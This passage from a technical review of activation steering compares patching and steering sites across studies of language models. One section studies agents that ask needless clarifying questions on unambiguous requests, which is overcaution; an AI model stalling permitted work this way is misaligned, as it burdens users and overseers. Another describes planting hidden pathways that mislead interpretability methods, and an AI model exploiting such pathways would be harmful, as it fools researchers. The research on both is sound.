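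The optimized edit is also much more powerful than a steering vector. The method restricts which heads the edit writes through, but the coefficient a·o in the formula depends on every head in the layer. An edit at one head can therefore use information from the other 31, for example to push harder when a false answer is coming, which creates a connection the original model didn't have. A fixed vector can't do this, so choosing heads carefully may still help when steering with fixed vectors.

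Results from editing weights may not carry over to steering activations. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of edit in Ace-Step, which generates music from a text prompt. Ace-Step has 24 cross-attention layers, which bring in information from the prompt, and patching identified two of them as the main carriers of concepts such as tempo and instruments. The paper scored each edit by how much it changed the concept for a given amount of disturbance to the rest of the music. Restricting difference-in-means steering to those two layers improved the score by about 40 percent compared with steering all 24, but restricting trained weight updates to the same two layers lowered it by 21 to 25 percent.

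Staniszewski and colleagues also steered the 22 layers other than the two that patching had identified. This usually had little effect on the concept and sometimes had the wrong effect, which is direct evidence that the rest of the model was a worse place for this kind of edit. The localized vectors also did better than the all-layer ones in all nine tests that combined two or three concepts. However, they didn't try other pairs of layers. A difference in means computed in layers where the concept has little influence may also be a poor vector, so an optimized edit might have worked in the other 22 layers.

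### A mixed case: agents that ask too many questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tested steering and training at the same located site in five language models. Each model received a small task, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items. The model was supposed to act if only one item was a draft for Sam, but most of the models usually asked which draft the user meant.

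At every layer, they trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would ask or act. They then set the activation's projection onto the probe's direction to a value beyond the average for runs in which the model acted. With the layer chosen on training examples, this edit turned 72 to 100 percent of unnecessary questions in new examples into actions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the edit changed no decisions at layers 12 and 20, 23 percent at layer 24, and 97 percent at layer 28. But in Phi-4, it changed 100 percent from layer 22 to layer 34.

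Editing along random directions changed at most one decision in 74, but this control was too weak. Zavattari and colleagues ran it only with a milder edit, which set the projection to its average for runs in which the model acted. The average along a random direction is nearly the same whether the model asks or acts, so the control barely changed the activation. Even along the probe's direction, the milder edit changed only 12 to 20 percent of decisions in four of the models. The direction for whether the request was ambiguous provided a better comparison. Probes could also read ambiguity accurately, but editing along its direction changed at most one decision in 74 in Qwen and none in 76 in Gemma.

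They then tried to make the correction permanent by training LoRAs on the same examples, either in a band of layers around the located site or in all layers. To pass, a model had to halve both the number of times an automated overseer stepped in and a broader measure of the burden of oversight. It could also lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and no more than 5 points on a test of other abilities.

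| Model | Depth of the steering site | Runs passed, located layers only | Runs passed, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 81% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In Qwen, training all layers made the model stop asking 11 to 14 legitimate questions, while training the located layers preserved enough of them for the model to pass. In Gemma, the located site was a poor choice for training but useful for steering. Training the located layers produced a model that never asked anything, but steering at the located layer only when probes detected an unnecessary question reduced the burden of oversight by 63 percent.

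The number of layers may explain part of this. In Gemma, training a very narrow band of layers couldn't teach the model the correction, and training 8 to 12 layers taught it to act on every request. The model learned to act on clear requests and keep asking about ambiguous ones only when the band covered 18 of the 26 layers. Comparing a narrow band with the whole model mixes the effect of location with the effect of training fewer weights. A comparison with an equally wide band elsewhere would have separated the two.

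Zavattari and colleagues also could not predict which models would benefit. Their first rule, based on the angle between the decision direction and a direction for always or never asking, fitted Qwen and Gemma but failed on OLMo-3. They then proposed a rule based on the depth of the site. The two rules gave opposite predictions for Phi-4, which they committed to before seeing the results. Both predictions were wrong, and they did not propose a third rule.

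### Controls for a claim about a site

The first control is to steer random sets with the same number of heads, from the same layers, as the selected set. If the selected set is no better than random, it has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 random sets. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), a control of this kind lowered Gemma-2-9B's average accuracy on reasoning and math from 83.96 to 79.08 percent, while another reasonable selection rule lowered it only to 83.12 percent. Using some form of selection mattered much more there than the choice of rule.

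The edits also need equal strength, so Raj reports the size of each edit relative to the norm of the residual stream, which helps separate the effect of the site from the effect of a larger edit. Staniszewski and colleagues instead adjusted the range of strengths so that every method caused the same maximum disturbance to the music. Matching the disturbance is closer to what a user cares about, because a site that allows a larger edit for the same disturbance may be the better one to steer.

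Each site should get an equally thorough search for its best edit. With fixed vectors, this means trying the same number of coefficients at each site. With trained edits, it means using the same data and objective, though other training settings may differ. Wang and Veitch found that small sets of heads needed faster training, so they used a learning rate 20 times as high for one head as for all heads. If they had used one rate for every set, the random heads might have looked useless.

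Experimenters should measure side effects at every site, and Raj argues that their claims about steering should name the abilities they checked. For example, after localized training, Gemma acted on all 100 clear requests, as it should, but also on all 100 ambiguous ones.

Beating random sites shows only that a site is better than a typical alternative. Most of the 24 single heads that Wang and Veitch drew at random did not match full training, so a located head could easily have beaten their average while being no better than the best five. To claim that a site is the best, the experimenter has to search the alternatives too and compare the best of them with that site on new prompts.

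*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) chooses where to steer by ranking token positions by the predicted effect of the steering edit, rather than by first locating the concept. Steering the top-ranked positions beat steering the same number of random ones in 19 of 20 settings, by an average of 44.2 percent. Steering the lowest-ranked positions usually did worse than steering random ones.

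## Whether steering works through the located pathway

A steering vector could make a model write in verse by creating roughly the state that the instruction "Respond in verse" produces, which later layers then process as usual. Or it could push later layers towards line breaks and poetic words along a route the instruction never uses. Patching scores come from runs with real instructions, so they should be a better guide to steering if the vector recreates the state those instructions produce.

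Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, under assumptions they consider realistic, a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching one produced by any prompt. A model with a limited context length can receive only finitely many prompts, so natural activations are scattered points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one almost never produces another. This holds even for a vector too short to affect the output, so the lack of an exact match is weak evidence that steering works by an unusual route. Experiments that examine what later layers do with the edited activation are more useful for testing whether steering works through the located pathway.

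### An edit that changes a state the model uses

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a task in which changing an internal state has a known consequence. The model reads a sequence of moves and writes down the state after each one. Each state has a visible part with four possible values and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves occur, but the hidden bit also depends on their order. Making move a and then move b gives the same visible part as b and then a, but the opposite hidden bit. The task has two versions, Q8 and D8, with different rules for updating the hidden bit.

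Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on this task and edited the residual stream at layer 12, at the token where the model had just written the current hidden bit. They averaged the activations for each state and built a 16-dimensional subspace from the differences between averages for the two values of the bit. The edit was

h ← h + UUᵀ(μ_new − μ_old)

where μ_old is the average activation for the current state, μ_new is the average for the same state with the hidden bit flipped, and the columns of U span the subspace. This resembles a subspace patch, with averages in place of a single source run. The written text still showed the old bit.

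If the model uses this activation as its record of the state, it should apply the next move to the edited state. Shih and colleagues tested this on cases where the old and edited states lead to different next bits. The model's answer matched the edited state 80 percent of the time in Q8 and 91 percent in D8, compared with about 2 percent for edits in random subspaces or outside the chosen one. Replacing the whole activation worked no better. One dimension was enough in Q8 and two in D8.

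An edit could also produce this result by pushing the model towards a particular next bit. The move-swap test rules this out by keeping the edited state fixed and changing the next move. A push towards a fixed answer would give the same bit after either move, whereas a changed state should give whichever bit the move implies. In Q8, the model gave the bit for the actual move 57 percentage points more often than the bit for the alternative move. In D8, the difference was 68 points.

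In a related test, Shih and colleagues copied in an activation from a real run that had reached the same state but then continued to a different bit. The model followed the current move, rather than repeating the other run's continuation, in 80 percent of Q8 cases and 90 percent of D8 cases.

The main result was slightly stronger in Mistral-7B, at 93 and 94 percent. These tests gave the models the correct states up to the edit. When the Qwen model wrote the states itself, agreement was still 90 percent in D8 but fell to 66 percent in Q8, below the 70 percent success threshold Shih and colleagues had set.

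The edit worked only in the copy of Qwen trained on the intermediate states. It left the original model at chance, along with another copy trained on the same moves and final answers but without those states. A probe could read the current bit perfectly in all three models, because the token at that position spells it out, but only the copy trained on the intermediate states used it. The experiment therefore shows that an edit can set a state that a model computes from, if the model was trained to write that state down. It doesn't show that models generally have such states for concepts like verse.

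### The route from the edited state to the answer

Shih and colleagues then looked for the connections through which the edit works by blocking 38 candidate connections and groups of components one at a time. They measured the edit's effect as the share of answers that followed the edited state minus the share that followed the original state.

In Q8, one attention connection in layer 22 carries the current hidden bit to the position where the model produces the next one. Blocking this connection cut the effect by 94 percent, from 0.595 to 0.035, and restoring it brought the effect back. Blocking any other candidate cut the effect by at most 15 percent.

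In D8, blocking the same connection removed only 24 percent. Blocking four connections together removed an average of 68.7 percent over ten sets of data, just below the 70 percent they had required for a strong result, so they rate it as partial. But blocking these four removed far more than blocking most other sets of four did. On the same scale as the 0.595 above, it removed 0.532, compared with a median of 0.055 for 1,000 random sets.

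Blocking a route during the edit gives direct evidence that the edit works through it. The two versions also show that a compact state doesn't guarantee a compact route, because in both the state takes up only one or two dimensions.

### A function vector in the same model

Shih and colleagues also steered the Q8 model with a function vector, the sum of average outputs from attention heads chosen by their effect on the answer. It produced the intended next state in 64.3 percent of new examples, compared with 80 percent for the state edit. Yet only 5.7 to 13.4 percent of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the state. They conclude that the vector did not directly set that state, although later layers could still have converted the vector into it.

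The overlap may matter more than it seems from these percentages. The function vector was 2.19 times as long as the state edit, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.254. Multiplying these gives 0.56, so along the state edit's direction, the function vector moved the activation a little over half as far as the state edit did. This could account for part of the function vector's success. Steering with the component along that direction removed would show how much.

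### Steering compared with the natural activation

Ordinary language tasks have no known rule for updating an internal state, so Shih and colleagues tested them differently. They chose two settings in which steering worked well: changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, with the vector added at layer 7, and translating from English to Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B, with the vector added at layer 8. They used 64 new prompts, each in a correct version and a version with the answers shuffled among the examples, and made every edit at the last token of the shuffled version.

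If a function vector recreates the model's natural state for the task, copying in the activation from the correct prompt at the same layer should also work. The vector should also still work after being shortened to the length of the natural difference between the two prompts. They scored each edit by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative:

effect = average gain from the edit / average gain from patching this layer and every later one

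| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activations at this and all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct prompt's activation at this layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference, lengthened to match the function vector | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for the other task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
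| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Neither prediction held. The natural activation at one layer and the shortened vectors each produced less than 2 percent of the reference effect. In Qwen, the full-length vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference and produced 54 percent of the reference effect. In Llama, they were 26 times as long and produced 82 percent.

The failure of the one-layer patch is less surprising given where the vectors come from. They are made from the outputs of heads in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama. In a normal run, these heads have not yet added anything to the stream at layer 7 or 8, so the natural activation there may contain little about the task. The experiment shows that steering did not recreate the natural state at the steered layer, but steering may still have led to something like the natural state by the layers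 that contain those heads.

Shih and colleagues have some evidence on this. They added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned the vector into the model's own representation of the task, the effect should survive the subtraction. With 14 vectors from four tasks, the effect disappeared unless they delayed the subtraction until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. By then, comparison vectors had also begun to affect the answer, so the test found no sign of an early, self-sustaining task state.

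Among vectors of the same length, only the function vector for the right task had a clear positive effect in Llama, whereas in Qwen the vector for the wrong task did at least as well. The alternative answer was always another word's answer to the same task, so adding a large vector might score well just by weakening the influence of the shuffled examples.

These settings differ in model, task, layer and strength, so they can't show that Llama is generally more selective than Qwen. Shih and colleagues also selected them for strong steering, so the settings don't show how often steering departs this far from natural activations.

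### How often edits rely on abnormal activity

Edits that large could activate dormant pathways like those in the debate over subspace patching. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily such pathways can mislead an experimenter. They added hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed exactly which edits depended on them.

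Distributed alignment search, when trained on these models to change "he" to "she" or the reverse, usually found the planted pathways. For the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of its successful edits relied on them. Measuring how far the edited activations were from natural ones did not reveal this. On this task, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did.

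The results were more reassuring in the unmodified models. Liu and Chen kept every later MLP neuron they analyzed within its activation range from normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. For standard patching, distributed alignment search and difference-in-means edits, at most 0.8 percent of successes relied heavily on activity outside the normal range. For difference in means with coefficients of up to 5, it was at most 0.2 percent.

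When steering succeeded through a planted pathway and individual neurons left their normal range, this check detected 80 to 94 percent of cases. It detected at most 2.6 percent when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. The tasks were also limited to simple choices between two words. The results suggest that moderate steering seldom drives single neurons outside their normal range, but they don't cover steering vectors dozens of times as long as the natural difference.

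Grant and colleagues argue that whether an unnatural activation is a problem depends on the researcher's claim. A researcher who claims that steering works through the heads found by patching has to rule out the possibility that the unnatural activation produces the effect through other routes.

### The connections that transmit a steering vector

Cheng and colleagues traced how a vector for refusal spreads through three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text. At each token of the reply where the two runs predicted different words, they used integrated gradients to estimate the effect of every connection after the steered layer.

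Between 8 and 11 percent of the connections were enough to recover 85 percent of the steering effect. The remaining connections on their own recovered almost none of it.

In two of the models, three vectors were also compared at the same layer, one from a difference in means and two from different kinds of training. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits shared about 90 percent of their connections. A circuit found with one vector also transmitted the effects of the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10 percent of the effect.

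Two vectors can therefore look different and still work in much the same way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For a small edit αv, the change in the logits is approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the activation. If v₀ is a vector for which Jv₀ = 0, then

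J(v + v₀) = Jv

so adding v₀ changes the vector but not the output. Successful steering therefore can't identify one vector as the direction the model uses. The proof depends on the linear approximation, which may fail for large edits.

Their experiments are less convincing. They added random vectors of length 1, which may be very short compared with the steering vector, so it isn't surprising that these had little effect. In one case, two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 led to similar sentiment in the text, but this could be because neither vector changed the sentiment much.

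*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) also reports that vectors from different methods had low similarity, even at layers where the steered activations closely matched those produced by a prompt. Comparing the resulting activations is therefore more informative than comparing the vectors.

Cheng and colleagues also tested which parts of attention the refusal vector depends on. Freezing all attention patterns (where heads attend) at their unsteered state weakened steering by an average of 8.83 percent, while freezing the values (what heads copy) weakened it by 64 percent. Removing the vector from the inputs of the MLP blocks weakened it by 45 percent. Steering thus worked mainly by changing what heads copied and what MLP blocks received, and depended little on changes in where heads attended.

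Freezing attention patterns during steering is one way to check a proposed pathway. In GPT-2's circuit for choosing a name, for example, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend. If steering still works with attention patterns frozen, its effect can't depend on changing where heads attend.

Attention patterns carry the effect of steering in some models. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studied looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, copying only the attention patterns from a steered run into an unsteered one gave 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 for full steering and none for the unsteered model.

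The circuit that Cheng and colleagues found shows how steering reaches the output. Showing that steering uses the model's normal pathway would require comparing this circuit with the one that operates when a prompt alone causes the behavior. Cheng and colleagues also studied only one concept, at one layer in each model.

### Different layers can use different routes

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors one layer at a time to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors at many layers improved accuracy by similar amounts. The change that an early vector caused at a later layer was nearly at right angles to the vector trained at that layer, which suggests that the early vector does not work by turning into the later one.

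In Qwen's last layer, the vector worked mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. One layer earlier, the vector worked mainly through the final MLP block and its direct effect on the logits. It hardly changed attention patterns.

When a layer scores well in a steering sweep, much of its score may therefore come from making a useful opening word more likely. These vectors were trained on correct answers, which rewards any shortcut that works, so difference-in-means vectors may be less prone to this problem. An easy test is to check which tokens steering makes more likely at the start of a reply.

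### A site where patching worked and steering fell short

*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) tested whether a site found by patching can also be steered. It used a very small model (25.7 million parameters) trained to predict how changing one variable affects another. On problems where the correlation in the evidence is misleading, the model's predictions followed the correlation even though its activations contained the correct causal structure. Xun fixed the criteria and the wording of every possible conclusion before collecting the data.

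Xun patched the activations at the evidence tokens in two middle layers, replacing them with those from a counterpart run that did not have the problem. This produced 89 percent of the change in the model's answers that blanking out the evidence would cause. The figure is an average over the 48 of 608 problems that met the conditions for the test.

Xun then steered at the located site. For each problem, the vector was the average activation with the evidence blanked out minus the average with it present. The test used 50 other problems and a different measure, a line fitted to the model's answers:

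predicted effect = a × true effect + b

A perfect model would have a = 1 and b = 0. Steering lowered b from 0.382 to 0.311 at a coefficient of 0.5 and to 0.264 at a coefficient of 1, while the target was 0.08. But at a coefficient of 1 it also lowered a from 0.824 to 0.572. Both fell by about 31 percent, which suggests that steering mostly shrank the model's answers without correcting them. Among 27 problems where the true effect was negative, the number of answers with the wrong sign fell only from 25 to 21.

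The gap may arise because patching gave every token its own replacement, whereas steering added one average vector to all of them, which loses any information in the differences between tokens. Xun concludes that no linear steering at this site can be sufficient, but the experiment tested only coefficients up to 1. Larger coefficients might work better, though not if the vector merely shrinks the answers.

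### Choosing a site from patching scores

A low patching score is a poor reason to rule out a layer for steering. In both of Shih and colleagues' language tasks, a function vector worked well at layers where single-layer patching had almost no effect, so keeping only the layers with high patching scores would have excluded good sites. Two selected settings are too few to establish how common this is, but they support adding a few low-scoring layers to the shortlist.

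A high patching score also doesn't guarantee that a fixed vector will work. Xun's result is only limited evidence of this, because it comes from one small model and a narrow range of coefficients. The person steering can check for this problem by simplifying a successful patch in steps. For the verse example, they would first patch each token separately, then add the pair's average difference to every token, and finally add the average difference over all pairs. If the effect disappears when they average over tokens, one vector for all positions is probably too crude. If it disappears when they average over pairs, the right edit probably depends on the question.

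Patching scores are also less relevant when steering needs a vector dozens of times as long as the natural difference, as it did in Shih and colleagues' two language tasks.

One can test whether steering works through particular heads by steering at an earlier layer while holding those heads at their unsteered outputs. If a vector meant to produce verse still does so, it can work without those heads, although backup heads may have taken over. Repeating the test with random heads from the same layers shows how much of any drop in the steering effect is specific to the located heads.

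The move-swap test could also be adapted to verse. With the steering vector applied, one could change another part of the prompt, such as asking for a four-line reply and then an eight-line one. If the vector acts like a request for verse, the poem's length should change to match. If the model produces the same line breaks and stock phrases each time, the vector is more likely pushing the output directly.
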